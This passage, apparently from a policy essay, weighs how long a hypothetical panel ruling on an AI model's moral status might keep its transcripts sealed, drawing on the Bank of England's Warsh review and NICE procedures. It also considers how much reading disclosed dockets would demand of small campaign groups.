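Warsh based the recommended delay on how long it takes to see from the economy whether a decision was sound, and on how long members serve. British business cycles had lasted about six years on average since 1955, and committee members had served about five. After five to ten years, readers could judge a decision fairly, and most of the people who made it would have moved on.

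Neither measure fits an AI model neatly. If the panel ruled in April 2027, the Bank's eight-year delay would keep the transcript sealed until April 2035. If the developer retired the model after 18 months and replaced each later version just as quickly, the model and four of its successors would be retired by then.

The panel may also have no equivalent of the end of a business cycle, because nobody may ever learn whether it was right. Warsh saw a related difficulty with the Bank's committee for preventing financial crises. When that committee does its job well, the disasters its members feared never happen, so its transcripts might do little to hold them to account. Warsh advised the Bank to revisit the question in three to five years.

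Releasing the transcript when the developer retires the model would be quicker, but it would let the developer choose the date. The same members might be judging the next version by then, and the developer could study how each of them had argued. If the transcript were released whenever a case reopened, a developer could ask for a review just to read it.

Tying the delay to members' terms would be safer. If members served a single six-year term, everyone at the April 2027 meeting would have left by April 2033. If the body also barred members from working for developers for two years after they left, an eight-year delay would cover that period too. The delay might have to be longer if terms were renewable. Members of NICE's standing committees usually serve three years at a time but can stay for ten, according to NICE's *Appointments to advisory bodies policy and procedure*.

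A panel that had to revise a ruling after a year couldn't wait for any of these dates, so the published reasons would have to contain what it needed, including which tests decided the case and what result would have changed each member's vote. The body could also split up its staff papers, publishing measurements of a model's internal states with the ruling and keeping the staff's advice sealed. Warsh wanted the Bank to hold back its briefings as long as the transcripts so that staff would give frank advice, but the measurements are most useful to other researchers while people are still using the model.

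### What a small group can afford to follow

Reading everything that is disclosed takes time. At 30 pages an hour, a 6,000-page docket would take 200 hours to read. NICE gives people 28 days to comment on draft guidance, which is about 140 working hours. At the end of that period, a campaign group with one full-time employee would still have 1,800 pages left to read and would not have started writing its comments. A developer could split the file among ten people and finish reading it in three days.

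A recent consultation suggests that companies and trade bodies tend to submit most of the comments in a docket. In the autumn of 2025 NICE received 525 comments from 36 respondents on changes to its manual. Companies and consultancies made up 19 of the 36 and sent 66 percent of the comments, while three trade bodies sent another 15 percent. These 22 respondents averaged about 19 comments each, and the others averaged about seven. The manual matters more to drug companies than to most patients, and the figures measure effort rather than influence, since NICE doesn't have to follow the side that writes most.

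The fully open regime would burden small groups the most, because they would have to watch the deliberations as well as read the file. The closed regime would place no burden on them, but they would have nothing to respond to. Under the mixed regime, they would not have to watch the deliberations but would still have to read the 6,000 pages. Holding hearings online would help a little. *Innovative Patient Involvement During Covid-19* reports that virtual meetings let more people observe NICE's committees by saving them the time and cost of travel.

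A good summary would help much more. When a company submits evidence to NICE, an academic group writes a critical report on that evidence, and NICE publishes the report with confidential passages removed. If a moral-status body commissioned a 150-page report of that kind, the campaign group's one employee could read it in five hours and then ask for the few studies that looked doubtful. The body could also let small groups submit questions that the developer would have to answer at the public hearing.
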